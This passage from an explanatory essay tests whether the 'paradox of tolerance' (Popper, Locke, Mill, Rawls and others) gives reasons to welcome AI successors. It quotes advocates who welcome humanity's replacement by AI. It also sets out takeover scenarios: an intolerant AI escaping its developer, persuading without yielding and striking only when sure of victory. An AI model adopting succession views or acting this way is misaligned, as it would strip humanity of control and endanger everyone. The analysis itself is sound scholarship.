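# The paradox of tolerance and AI successors that would not tolerate others

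## The argument and its terms

AI succession is the passing of control over the long-term future from humanity to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Humans might go extinct, or they might live on in comfort while AI systems decided what happened next. Some researchers and executives welcome the prospect, and some of the sympathy for their view draws on the widely shared ideal that an open-minded person with broad concern for others should not insist that the future belong to creatures like herself. One reply, from the theory of toleration, is that tolerance has always been owed only to those who return it, so tolerance gives nobody a reason to welcome a successor that would wipe out every way of life but its own. Whether the reply succeeds depends on the meaning of several words that people on both sides use loosely.

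Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial, error and reward), has publicly welcomed AI successors, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly has too. Sutton once asked an audience to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone, and then asked whether that would be "so bad", since humanity too had predecessors. *Can Humanity Survive AI* dates the question to 2015 and adds his later advice that "we should not resist succession". The abstract of Sutton (2026), *The future of AI*, describes AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, to be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Page reportedly told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against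 building superintelligent AI for the foreseeable future, quote Sutton's question and Page's remarks in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the If Anyone Builds It site. In 2026 Musk testified that Page had also called human extinction "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Musk, who disagreed with Page, is the source for this harshest version of Page's view, and Fortune (2026) also attributes its account of the "specieist" remark to him.

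*The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses "successionism" for ideologies that present humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. A person can believe this replacement is inevitable and still dread it. Sutton argues that it is both inevitable and desirable, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", a condition his critics seldom quote.

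### Cosmopolitanism

Cosmopolitanism is an old name for the ideal of openness. Every version of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), centers on the idea that all human beings, whatever their political affiliation, are or could be citizens of a single community. Diogenes the Cynic first expressed the idea explicitly in the fourth century BCE, when he was asked where he came from and called himself a citizen of the world. Eighteenth-century writers often used "cosmopolitan" more loosely, for a person free of local prejudice. Immanuel Kant meant more exactly that all rational beings belong to one moral community, which does not restrict membership to humans. Other philosophers based membership on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, which can also include other kinds of beings.

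Yudkowsky extends the idea to aliens and machines. In *Cosmopolitan value*, he uses "cosmopolitan" to imply a standpoint tolerant of entities and ways that at first seem strange. He supports this standpoint by pointing to history, in which people have repeatedly met strangers, found their ways repugnant or merely confusing, later brought them into the circle of concern, and looked back on the change as moral progress. A cosmopolitan learns from this pattern and grants in advance that unfamiliar beings may have valuable lives.

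This report uses "cosmopolitanism" to mean the view that moral concern and respect extend to all persons or minds, however different their ways of life. Unconditional cosmopolitanism also extends that respect to every mind's aims, including the aim of ending all other minds. Someone can easily hold the first view without the second. A prison doctor can care whether a murderer suffers without wanting him to succeed in killing again. Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they care about the welfare of minds whose values are nothing like their own, take much the same attitude to AI.

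### Tolerance

Tolerance means not interfering with something one objects to, even though one could. The political theorist Rainer Forst divides this attitude into three components, which are objection, acceptance and rejection. One of his passing examples, the smell of a particular food, shows how they fit together.

Suppose a tenant is disgusted by the smell of the fermented fish that her downstairs neighbour cooks every evening. Her disgust is her objection. Without it she would be indifferent or would approve, and Forst (2017), in *Between Domination and Justice*, points out that neither attitude is tolerance. She also believes that people should be free to eat what they like at home. This belief is her reason for acceptance, and it outweighs her disgust without removing it. Then one night the neighbour starts grilling over charcoal indoors, and the fumes endanger the whole building.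 The tenant now has a reason for rejection, and she calls the landlord. The danger is a much weightier reason than her dislike of the smell, and it has to be, because her reason for acceptance had already outweighed that dislike.

Forst's analysis does not specify the reasons for objecting, accepting and rejecting. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Toleration*, he calls toleration a "normatively dependent concept", meaning that these reasons must come from some other moral source. Anyone who claims that tolerance stops at the intolerant therefore has to explain why the limit falls there.

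The reciprocity condition, the rule that tolerance is owed only to those who tolerate others, is a claim of this kind about the rejection component. Its weaker form, reciprocity of conduct, requires people to leave others alone, whatever they believe. Its stronger form, reciprocity of principle, also requires them to accept that others are owed tolerance. Suppose the neighbour believes that nobody else in the building has any right to cook, but keeps the opinion to himself. He satisfies reciprocity of conduct but not reciprocity of principle. If he cuts off the gas to the other flats, he fails both.

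Philosophers disagree about whether a person must have the power to interfere in order to be tolerant. Cohen (2004), in *What Toleration Is*, requires that she at least believe she could interfere, because otherwise she is merely enduring what she cannot change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* requires actual power, to distinguish toleration from cowardice or weakness of will. Forst argues that even a powerless minority can be tolerant if it holds that it would not suppress others even if it could.

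Humans can still decide whether to build an AI successor and how much control to give it. If one took over completely, people who knew they could not stop it would be enduring its rule rather than tolerating it, on Cohen's account. On Forst's, they could still have a tolerant attitude, though it would no longer affect the outcome. Human tolerance can therefore make a difference mainly before a handover, and afterwards the outcome depends on how tolerant the successor is.

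### Tolerating, welcoming, creating and handing over power

Arguments about alien minds tend to confuse four acts: tolerating a being that already exists, welcoming it, creating it, and giving it power. A reason for doing one of these is seldom enough to justify the next.

Tolerating a being means only leaving it alone despite objecting to it. Welcoming it means being glad that it is there, which is hard to combine with objecting to it. As Cohen puts it, "one does not tolerate what one promotes". A duty to tolerate the fish-eating neighbour does not include a duty to be pleased that he moved in.

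Creating a being raises a different question from tolerating one, because before it exists there is nobody to leave alone. A couple who decide against having children are not intolerant of the children they might have had, and a laboratory that declines to build a certain kind of mind is in a similar position. Someone can also be willing to create a successor without welcoming the end of humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They consider creating a successor to pass on what was valuable in humanity if climate change or an incurable virus brings it close to extinction anyway.

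Handing over power is the most serious of the four, since those who give up control may be unable to take it back. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish it sharply from creation. They can imagine a diverse civilisation of the distant future deliberately creating minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, with guardrails in place, but they rule out giving such a mind absolute power. Kinship does not settle whether a transfer of power is safe. When Sutton suggested that humans could choose to regard AI systems as their offspring, Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to it.

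Enthusiasts for succession often combine these acts in a single phrase. A press report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes a symposium that the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held on the "worthy successor". He defines the term by saying that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence that one would "gladly prefer" to humanity to determine the future of life. This aim combines creating the successor, welcoming it and transferring power to it, which is more than tolerating it. Sutton instead moves from one act to another. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist the rise of AI. The argument about slavery concerns the treatment of minds that exist. Someone could accept all of it, free every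 AI system that deserved freedom, and still refuse to put any of them in charge.

AI developers and their critics already dispute whether to let AI systems take charge, a plan they call "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the newsletter writer TheZvi claims that most AI companies know how unwanted the plan is and have no better one, but also reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows it.

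### The argument in four steps

With the terms fixed, the reply to those who would welcome a successor runs as follows.

1. Tolerance is owed only to those who return it.
2. Openness to alien minds is a form of tolerance.
3. Some AI successors would use their power to end other ways of life or to prevent them from arising.
4. So openness to alien minds gives no reason to welcome those successors.

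A well-known precursor to the argument is the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that unlimited tolerance leads to the disappearance of tolerance. The argument is also closely related to what Yudkowsky and Soares call "something like a cosmic paradox of tolerance".

Step 1 is the reciprocity condition, and Forst finds the idea behind it in most of the classical texts on toleration. He also calls the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant" potentially dangerous, because the charge of intolerance is so often itself one-sided and intolerant. Reciprocity is also not the only reason to tolerate others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the desire for it as one good reason among several, alongside respect for autonomy, pacifism, kindness and modesty about one's own judgment. A party that does not reciprocate may therefore lose the tolerance based on reciprocity but still be tolerated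 for other reasons. A committed pacifist, for example, does not take up arms just because the other side has. The next three sections test step 1 by examining what Popper wrote, whether liberal thinkers made tolerance depend on reciprocity, and whether refusing to tolerate the intolerant is consistent. A later section on enforcement considers how much the condition matters when a party is strong enough to ignore it.

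Step 2 is probably the weakest of the four, though it looks harmless. If openness is only tolerance, the conclusion follows too easily, because tolerance alone never gives a reason to welcome anything, even a gentle successor. Steps 1 and 3 are then unnecessary. But few cosmopolitans mean so little by openness. Yudkowsky's cosmopolitan expects that, once she understood a bizarre alien civilisation, she would value its galaxy no less than her own, which is closer to esteem than to tolerance.

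To apply the argument to a cosmopolitan, a defender has to add that attitudes more generous than tolerance are at least as conditional as tolerance is. This is somewhat plausible, because if we do not owe the intolerant even non-interference, it is hard to see how we could owe them a welcome. But people also value things for reasons other than obligation. They admire tigers, for example, which give them nothing in return. A cosmopolitan might value an alien mind in the same way, and the section on unconditional cosmopolitanism considers whether she could do so consistently if that mind would destroy everything else she values.

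Step 3 is the modest factual claim that some successors would behave this way. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, holding that most possible minds do not endorse cosmopolitanism and that a superintelligence without cosmopolitan values would probably consume so many resources that it left no room for other civilisations in its region of the universe. In Yudkowsky's view, the disagreement with people who would let AI systems go their own way is largely about such predictions and hardly at all about how far moral concern should extend. If he is right, many of those people would stop welcoming the successor once they expected it to be intolerant. The section on which successors would fail the condition discusses the hard part, which is how to tell tolerant successors from intolerant ones.

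The conclusion, step 4, removes only one reason for welcoming certain successors. It does not affect reasons that do not rest on tolerance, such as Sutton's pride in a great transition. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, offers another such reason, that AI systems inherit human culture and so merit the indulgence that evolved creatures show their descendants. The section on objections covers such arguments. Step 4 also does not show that every alien successor would be bad. A very strange one might leave ample room for others, and the argument does not address whether humanity should be glad of it.

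An AI's intolerance does not by itself entitle humans to do whatever they like to it. Forst notes that reasons for rejection do not settle which means of intervention are appropriate. Shutting down an existing mind may need a stronger justification than never building it.

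## What Popper's paradox of tolerance says

Popper's paradox of tolerance takes up one paragraph of an endnote, note 4 to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), his attack on Plato's political philosophy and its heirs. Decades later he was still warning readers not to make too much of it. James Kierstead and Brian Boyd, in Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, quote a 1978 letter to an editor who wanted to reprint part of the paragraph. Popper would agree only if she printed all of it, including the opening words "Less well known", because he had proposed the paradox "only incidentally". Most people who cite it today quote only a sentence or two, and what Popper seems to recommend depends heavily on which sentences they choose.

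### Note 4, sentence by sentence

Popper begins by claiming that unlimited tolerance "must lead to the disappearance of tolerance". His reason is that if tolerant people are not prepared to defend their society against an onslaught by the intolerant, the intolerant will destroy them, and tolerance with them. Up to this point he has discussed an attack and a failure to resist it, and has not mentioned speech.

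Popper then adds that he does not mean we should always suppress people for voicing intolerant philosophies. As long as we can answer them with rational argument and public opinion keeps them in check, he says, suppression would be "most unwise". This is a judgment about prudence, and he does not claim here that the intolerant have a right to speak.

Popper claims a right to suppress the intolerant "if necessary even by force" because milder methods may stop working. The intolerant may refuse to argue, denounce all argument as deceptive, forbid their followers to listen to it, and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols". Popper does not specify where force becomes permissible between the refusal to argue and the use of weapons.

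Popper therefore concludes that we should claim, "in the name of tolerance, the right not to tolerate the intolerant". A right is weaker than a duty because its holder may choose not to use it, and the earlier restriction implies that a sensible society will often make that choice.

Popper adds that any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law". He writes that we should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, just as we treat incitement to murder, kidnapping or the revival of the slave trade. These lines go further than the rest of the paragraph because they concern what people preach as well as what they do.

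Later in the note, Popper comes very close to the reciprocity condition when he demands a government that "tolerates all who are prepared to reciprocate, i.e. who are tolerant". Read literally, this promises tolerance to everyone who will return it but leaves open what the others are owed. He answered that question in a 1963 lecture in Delhi, which Kierstead and Boyd quote, by saying that the tolerant have no obligation to tolerate those who do not reciprocate. His 1981 essay "On Toleration" shows that he had in mind something much nearer to reciprocity of conduct than to reciprocity of principle. There he discusses minorities that accept a principle of intolerance, and so fail reciprocity of principle, but he says that our duty to tolerate such a minority ends when it "begins to act violently".

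### The paradoxes of freedom and democracy

Popper discusses the paradox of tolerance alongside two others that he draws from his reading of Plato. The paradox of freedom is that a complete absence of restraint leads to very great restraint, because it leaves the bully free to enslave the meek. In the *Republic*, Plato describes citizens who ignore the laws because they want no master, and he traces tyranny to this excess of liberty. Popper accepts this point but rejects Plato's use of it.

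The paradox of democracy is that a majority may decide that a tyrant should rule. Popper credits the philosopher Leonard Nelson with first reading Plato's criticism of democracy in this way. In the chapter's main text, Popper says that a democrat whose only principle is majority rule must then both oppose the tyrant, since tyranny is not majority rule, and accept him, since the majority chose him. Popper thinks that every simple answer to the question "Who should rule?" has the same problem. If the wisest man rules, he may decide in his wisdom that the best man should rule instead, and the best man may decide in his goodness to hand power to the majority.

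Popper avoids the paradox of democracy by asking instead how we can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He uses "democracy" to mean a form of government that people can get rid of without bloodshed, and he bases the case for it on the evil of tyranny. A democrat who accepts this case can resist an elected tyrant without contradicting himself. Popper believes that a similar reformulation removes the paradox of tolerance. A later section discusses whether it makes intolerance of the intolerant consistent.

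The paradox of tolerance differs from the paradox of democracy in that it involves no contradiction. The naive democrat's principle requires contradictory things of him, whereas unlimited tolerance clearly requires people to leave everybody alone, and Popper objects to what happens to those who do. (Both principles count as self-defeating, and the section on unconditional cosmopolitanism distinguishes the several senses of that word.) In the Delhi lecture he told a story about a community in the Indian jungle that disappeared because it believed all life was holy, including that of tigers. "Unfortunately the tigers did not reciprocate," he said. The villagers' creed was consistent, but it left them defenceless.

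### Where the prediction fails

The paradox of tolerance is therefore a prediction, which comes true only if the intolerant are strong enough to win when nobody uses force against them, and argument and public opinion are too weak to stop them. Popper's claim that unlimited tolerance "must" lead to the disappearance of tolerance is too strong. Suppose a sect of forty people in a country of fifty million wants to ban every other religion. The country can leave the sect alone forever without losing anything.

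The reciprocity condition leads to a different conclusion about the forty sectarians. They do not accept that others are owed tolerance, so on the stronger form of the condition they are owed none themselves, however weak they are. The conclusions differ because Popper's prediction is about danger and the condition is about what people owe one another. John Rawls's narrower rule, covered in the next section, leads to the same conclusion as the prediction here. The tigers are the opposite case, since they cannot break an agreement but it was still unwise to let them wander through the village.

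The prediction supports the claim that a society which tolerates a strong and intolerant party is likely to lose its tolerance. It does not establish the broader claim in step 1 of the argument about AI successors, that tolerance is owed only to those who return it. But the limited claim may be enough in the case of a successor that could and would end other ways of life.

Evidence from human politics is mixed. In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk writes that fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage deeply immoral. Today a large majority support same-sex marriage and see nothing wrong with interracial marriage, although the United States restricts speech unusually little. He finds similar changes in Western Europe, South America and much of East Asia, and concludes that intolerant views do not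 generally win when governments leave them uncensored. This is good evidence that uncensored intolerance does not always win, but weaker evidence that the danger is small, because his examples come from democracies that survived.

Popper's own example was Germany before 1933. He said in Delhi that the Weimar Republic tolerated Hitler, but Hitler did not reciprocate. Mounk replies that German officials repeatedly banned Nazi newspapers. They failed to stop the violence of the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, and sympathetic judges let it pass. If Mounk is right, the fall of the republic supports Popper's prediction about leaving force unresisted, but not the idea that more censorship would have saved the country.

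### How much Popper would suppress

Many people know the paradox only from a cartoon, popular on social media, in which Popper explains why a tolerant society must outlaw the Nazis. Kierstead and Boyd note that the cartoon leaves out the part of Popper's paragraph from "In this formulation" to "fists or pistols", which contains both the restriction and the reason for using force. Others have redrawn the cartoon with Islamists, anti-capitalists or Chinese communists as the villains.

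Mounk objects to this use of Popper to justify censorship. He separates the violently intolerant, who attack minorities or try to overthrow the social order, from people who only hold and express contempt for other groups. He argues that a free society may criticise and shun the second group, and may forbid them to discriminate in commercial life, but may not jail them for their beliefs. He thinks Popper would have agreed. Kierstead and Boyd reach nearly the same conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including letters in which Popper urged tolerance even of "what we regard as a basically dangerous lie". Popper wrote in "On Toleration" that intolerant groups should be free to publish their theories as long as they offer them as rational proposals.

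The closing lines on incitement are hard to reconcile with this reading. The journalist Will Harvie cited them in 2019 to show that Popper would have banned more than violence. Kierstead and Boyd answer that murder, kidnapping and slavery are all egregious forms of violence, so Popper must have meant incitement to something comparably grave. But Popper lists those crimes to say that the law should treat incitement to intolerance the same way, so he is adding an offence to the list. *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, argues that the note doesn't support laws against hate speech, but it avoids the difficulty by ending its quotation just before these lines. The cartoon's defenders also quote selectively, leaving out the middle of the paragraph.

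Popper's later work does not entirely remove the tension. In 1981 he also wrote that we need not tolerate "even the threat of intolerance", and he criticised the view that we must tolerate anything short of a violent act. On balance, he seems to have settled on violence and serious threats of it as the limit of tolerance, though in one sentence in 1945 he had been willing to go further.

### Marcuse and the question of who decides

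The philosopher Herbert Marcuse also believed that Germany had tolerated the Nazis for too long, but drew a far more sweeping conclusion. In *Repressive Tolerance*, Marcuse (1965) argued that free discussion leads people towards the truth only if they can think for themselves. In the affluent democracies of his day, he thought, a few powerful interests controlled the media and had shaped public opinion before any debate began. He complained of newscasters who reported the torture and murder of civil rights workers in the tone they used for the stock market. Marcuse thought that argument and public opinion, which Popper relied on to keep the intolerant in check, had both stopped working.

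Marcuse therefore proposed to withdraw tolerance "before the deed", while a movement was still only speaking and publishing. His targets included groups that promoted aggressive policies, armament, chauvinism or racial and religious discrimination, and also groups that opposed the extension of social security and medical care. He acknowledged that this meant intolerance towards the Right and tolerance towards the Left. If Germany had silenced the Nazi leaders when they began campaigning, he wrote, humanity would have had a chance of avoiding Auschwitz and a world war. He accepted that only extreme danger to the whole of society could justify suspending free speech. But he maintained that society had been in such danger ever since the defeat of fascism, which made the emergency power permanent.

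Marcuse held that everyone who had learned to think rationally and autonomously would decide which movements were regressive, but he conceded that in an indoctrinated society few people would qualify. He did not explain how to identify them. In a 1968 postscript, he admitted that his proposal presupposed the radical goal it was supposed to achieve.

Mounk objects that the people who decide whom to censor are almost by definition the powerful. As the Nazis and other nationalists gained power in Weimar Germany, the authorities increasingly turned to outlawing left-wing speech. This objection counts heavily against Marcuse and also applies to Popper's closing lines, since some official would have to decide what "preaching intolerance" means. Popper was better prepared for it, because he expected bad rulers and wanted the public to be able to dismiss them. In *Utopia and Violence* (*Hibbert Journal*,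 1948), he also called for institutions that could distinguish aggression from resistance to aggression, and he cited the legal rule that nobody is a good judge of his own case. A limit based on violence leaves such institutions less room for abuse, because an attack is usually easier to recognise than a harmful opinion.

### Popper's conditions and a powerful AI

Popper was thinking of human movements, which start small, need followers and usually show their contempt for argument. An AI system strong enough to take over might differ from them in all three respects.

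Popper's prediction would apply more securely to an AI that would not tolerate others than to any political party. The forty sectarians were harmless because they were weak, and this AI would not be weak. Popper also observed that no ruler has ever had unchecked power, since even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police, henchmen and hangmen and has to make concessions to them. He expected this to hold "as long as men remain human", but an AI that could run its own factories and weapons would not need henchmen.

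Public opinion would be a poor check on an intolerant AI successor. Disapproval hurts a movement that needs recruits and votes, but a system that needs neither could ignore it. Disapproval could still restrain the company building the system, but only until the system escaped the company's control.

Popper's condition about argument is the hardest to apply. The warning signs in his note are a refusal to debate and orders to followers not to listen. An intolerant AI might show neither sign, debating anyone courteously and usually winning. Popper gave a more demanding test in *Utopia and Violence*, where he defined reasonableness as a readiness to be convinced as well as to convince, and noted that propaganda often uses argument too. By this standard, a system that argued very well but could never be persuaded to change course would be engaging in propaganda.

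But readiness to be convinced cannot be the whole test, because many harmless people would fail it. Popper himself held that science cannot settle a choice between ultimate ends, and he admitted that his own rationalism rested on an "irrational faith". A monk whom no argument could persuade to leave his monastery threatens nobody. An AI just as stubbornly devoted to composing music would be no more of a threat, if it were content to leave room for everyone else. A fixed aim becomes dangerous when it requires the end of other ways of life, because then nobody can talk the system out of it. As Popper wrote of people who admire violence, "you cannot, by means of argument, make people listen to argument". He thought that only the threat of counter-violence restrained them, and a party that could win outright would have little reason to fear that threat.

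The closing lines of Popper's paragraph on tolerance concern preaching and incitement, which an AI might never need. Taken literally, they would apply more readily to a human who publicly urged the creation of an intolerant successor than to the successor itself. Popper's later position would let that person publish the case for such a successor as a rational proposal and let others refute it.

Most human movements also give some warning. The SA used violence and intimidation in the later years of the Weimar Republic, before the Nazis controlled the state. Popper gave up his absolute commitment to non-violence only after they had taken power, and he still had time to emigrate. A system that waited until it was certain of victory before attacking would give no such warning, so anyone who waited for "fists or pistols" would act too late. This is an argument for acting before the deed, as Marcuse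 wanted, and it raises the same question of who decides. The companies that build AI systems would be judges in their own case, and so, to some extent, would humanity as a whole.

Declining to build a suspect AI system silences nobody, unlike Marcuse's proposal to silence living people for their opinions. But if the system already exists, can be wronged and has not attacked anyone, shutting it down because of what it might believe is much closer to the kind of suppression Popper opposed. He called suppression most unwise as long as other checks still work.

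## Whether liberal tolerance has depended on reciprocity

The claim that tolerance has always been owed only to those who return it is partly historical, so counterexamples can refute it. Liberals have not always required people to accept the principle that others are owed tolerance. The claim is much more plausible if it means only that liberals have always required people to tolerate others in practice.

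Reciprocity was also seldom liberals' reason for favouring tolerance. David Heyd (1996) points out in the introduction to *Toleration* that John Locke argued that forcing people to believe is counterproductive, and that John Stuart Mill appealed to the value of personal autonomy. Both reasons apply to intolerant people too, since a bigot's beliefs are as hard to change by force as anyone else's. Where these writers do bring in reciprocity, they use it to limit a tolerance they have already defended on other grounds.

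### Locke's exclusions

Locke's argument in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) starts from the premise that people form governments to protect their lives, liberty and property, while each person's salvation remains his own business. Locke says that a Catholic does his neighbour no injury by believing that what the neighbour calls bread is really the body of Christ. As the philosopher Eric Mack puts it in *Locke on Toleration*, the magistrate has no authority over religious beliefs and practices that do not trespass on the rights of others. This argument does not depend on whether the Catholic would leave his neighbour alone if their positions were reversed.

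Locke nevertheless lists several kinds of people who have no right to be tolerated, including those who claim privileges for their own sect. He admits that no sect openly teaches that its members may break their promises or that the whole world belongs to them, but he finds the same doctrines in disguise. A sect that teaches that "faith is not to be kept with heretics" is claiming a licence to break promises, he argues, because it decides who is a heretic. A sect that says dominion is founded in grace is claiming to own everything, because its members count themselves among the truly pious. Locke also denies a right to toleration to anyone who will not "own and teach the duty of tolerating all men" in matters of religion.

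Locke's refusal to tolerate people who will not both accept and teach the duty of toleration is a demanding form of reciprocity of principle. But his reason for it concerns conduct. He thinks such people want tolerance only until they are strong enough to seize the government and their neighbours' estates, so he treats what a sect teaches as evidence of what it will do with power. His rule would still exclude a sect that refused to teach toleration but could be relied on never to seize anything, even though his reason for the rule would not apply to it.

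Locke's other exclusions have less to do with reciprocity. He would not tolerate a church whose members, simply by joining, put themselves under the protection and service of a foreign prince. His example is a Muslim living among Christians who owes blind obedience to the Mufti of Constantinople, who himself obeys the Ottoman emperor. Readers have usually taken Catholics and the pope to be the real target. Locke worries that such a believer answers to a foreign ruler, even though the believer himself might be entirely tolerant.

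Locke also excludes atheists. He argues that promises and oaths do not bind someone who does not believe in God, and that people who undermine all religion cannot claim toleration in the name of religion. The first reason is distantly related to reciprocity, since someone whose promises do not bind him cannot credibly assure others that he will return their tolerance. But the rule excludes even an atheist who has never troubled anybody.

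Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, says that Locke excluded Catholics and atheists from toleration because they seemed clearly dangerous to civil society, and that more historical experience would presumably have shown him he was wrong. Rawls contrasts him with Thomas Aquinas, who argued that if forgers deserve death then heretics do too, because corrupting the faith is worse than counterfeiting money. Experience could not have corrected Aquinas's premise, because it was a matter of faith. Locke inferred how people would behave from what they believed, at a time when few states had tried tolerating them. Anyone who predicts an AI successor's conduct from its stated values could easily make the same mistake, with even less experience to go on.

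### Sincere persecutors and harmful acts

Locke's contemporary Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant in exile in Rotterdam, based tolerance on conscience. His *Philosophical Commentary* (1686–88) attacks the use of a line from one of Christ's parables, "compel them to come in", to justify forced conversion. Bayle argued that people must follow their conscience even when it is mistaken, because acting against it means doing what they believe God forbids. Forcing a heretic to conform therefore forces him to sin. Bayle added that if the true church may persecute, every church that believes itself true will claim the same right.

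Bayle's defence of the mistaken conscience faces a problem with the sincere persecutor. If a man sincerely believes that God commands him to burn heretics, the principle seems to oblige him to burn them. Bayle conceded that the man must follow his conscience, but denied that this made him innocent, since people can be to blame for their errors. He also held that magistrates may stop and punish the man whatever he believes, because their job is to keep the peace. A sincere conviction can therefore explain and even partly excuse an attack without entitling the attacker to be left alone while he carries it out. The same would hold for an AI system, even if its aims were authentically its own.

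Bayle believed that Catholics would persecute wherever they could. He was willing to deny them the power to do so, but he opposed attacks on their persons and property and would have let them worship in private. Locke was harsher, saying that such people had no right to toleration at all. Bayle was less generous to atheists than his reputation suggests. In an earlier book he had argued that a society of atheists could live decently, yet in the *Commentary* he allowed magistrates to punish them, because an atheist cannot plead that he is obeying God.

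Mill tied the limits of tolerance even more clearly to conduct. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use power over someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this principle as the most famous argument for toleration of the nineteenth century. The principle applies to what people do to each other and does not require them to believe in it. Mill would let a newspaper print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the police arrest someone who shouted it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same rule, someone may publish the view that the state should silence all heretics.

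Mill detested the Mormons' polygamy but opposed sending anyone to suppress them by force, as long as their conduct met two conditions: they attacked no other people and let dissatisfied members leave.

Mill's harm principle identifies acts that society may stop, whereas the reciprocity condition identifies people who lose their claim to tolerance. Mill would have a burglar arrested for failing to leave others alone, but the burglar would keep his freedom to worship as he likes and to hold unpopular opinions. A strict reading of reciprocity of conduct would take those freedoms away too. Hardly any liberal has held so strict a view, but nearly all accept that nobody has a claim to be left alone while interfering with others.

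Mill withheld liberty from some people who had harmed nobody. He limited his principle to members of a "civilized community" and thought despotism could be legitimate over peoples he judged not yet able to improve through free discussion. This exception suited the East India Company, where he spent his career. It depends on a supposed capacity rather than on reciprocity, which is a further reason to doubt that liberals have "always" drawn the line in the same place.

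The philosopher David Lewis (1989), in *Mill and Milquetoast*, shows how little reciprocity of conduct can demand. He says a few bohemian districts can go a long way towards making toleration available to the people who need it. If an intolerant majority never get around to cleaning up these districts, then "even they are participating in the institutions of toleration". They may loathe the bohemians and believe they have every right to evict them. They can comply out of laziness alone, in which case the bohemians are safe only as long as the laziness lasts.

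### Rawls on the intolerant sect

Rawls devotes section 35 to the question. He judges principles of justice by asking whether people would agree to them in the "original position", an imagined situation of equality in which nobody knows their own religion or moral convictions. He thinks they would insist on equal liberty of conscience. He then imagines a sect that rejects this liberty appearing in a society with just institutions. He asks whether the sect could complain if others refused to tolerate it, when the others would have a right to refuse, and for what purpose they could use that right.

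Rawls answers that the sect would have no right to complain. He understands a complaint as a protest made in good faith that appeals to a principle both sides accept. A sect that would suppress other faiths if it could does not accept that suppressing faiths is wrong, so it cannot appeal to that principle if it is suppressed.

Rawls considers the intolerant man's reply that he makes no exception for himself, because his principle is that everybody should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls answers that even if everyone ought to obey God, it does not follow that any person or institution has the authority to decide for others what God requires. People in the original position would each keep that decision for themselves. The man's principle therefore cannot settle disputes between citizens who disagree about what God requires.

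Rawls denies that other people may suppress the sect just because it cannot complain, although his argument so far seems to support the claim that tolerance is owed only to those who return it. Justice is violated "whenever equal liberty is denied without sufficient reason", and anyone may protest against an injustice. For example, on Rawls's account a prisoner who acknowledges no moral principles would have no title to complain if the guards beat him, but the beating would still be unjust and his cellmate could object to it.

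The argument about AI successors depends on what "owed" means in step 1. Philosophers often distinguish a duty owed to a particular person, who can complain if it is broken, from a duty that people have without owing it to anyone in particular. Rawls's citizens have a natural duty to uphold a just constitution, and other people's readiness to act unjustly does not release them from it. One could therefore say that they owe the sect nothing and must tolerate it anyway. Step 1 would then be true, but it would establish only that the intolerant have lost their standing to complain, and restricting them would require a further reason.

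Rawls argues that the tolerant may restrict an intolerant sect when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger, because justice does not require anyone to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. This condition rules out restrictions based on pretext or panic. The preceding section of *A Theory of Justice* also requires that limits on liberty of conscience rest on evidence of a kind everyone can accept, and that the harm to public order be reasonably certain or imminent. A possible harm is not enough, and in some cases neither is a probable one.

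Rawls thinks Jean-Jacques Rousseau failed this standard. Rousseau would have refused to tolerate religions that teach there is no salvation outside the church, because he believed people could not live in peace with neighbours they thought damned. His theory was plausible, but experience did not support it.

When the constitution is secure, Rawls sees no reason to deny an intolerant sect its freedom. He thinks people tend to become loyal over time to a just constitution that protects their liberties, so the sect will probably lose its intolerance. Locke had similarly hoped that if the law obliged all churches to teach liberty of conscience as everyone's natural right, their meetings would become as peaceful as any others. Rawls relies on the experience of living in freedom instead of on compulsory teaching. But he allows that a sect might start out strong enough to impose its will at once,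 or grow too fast for loyalty to develop. Whether to restrict it would then be a "practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve".

The political theorist Vicente Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People* (2010), calls the hope that intolerant groups will become tolerant empirically dubious. A group that fails to win over the majority may stay on the fringe, where alienation may make it more radical. This is a reasonable objection to Rawls's psychological forecast, but not to his rule, which requires only that the constitution be safe. If that condition held, citizens would be right to leave a sect alone even if it stayed small and hateful for two hundred years, contrary to Rawls's forecast.

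Rawls says the tolerant may restrict liberty only to protect equal liberty under a just constitution. They may not curtail some people's liberty just to increase the total liberty of everyone else. A harmless sect therefore remains free even if suppressing it would make its neighbours feel a little freer.

### Groups that are intolerant among themselves

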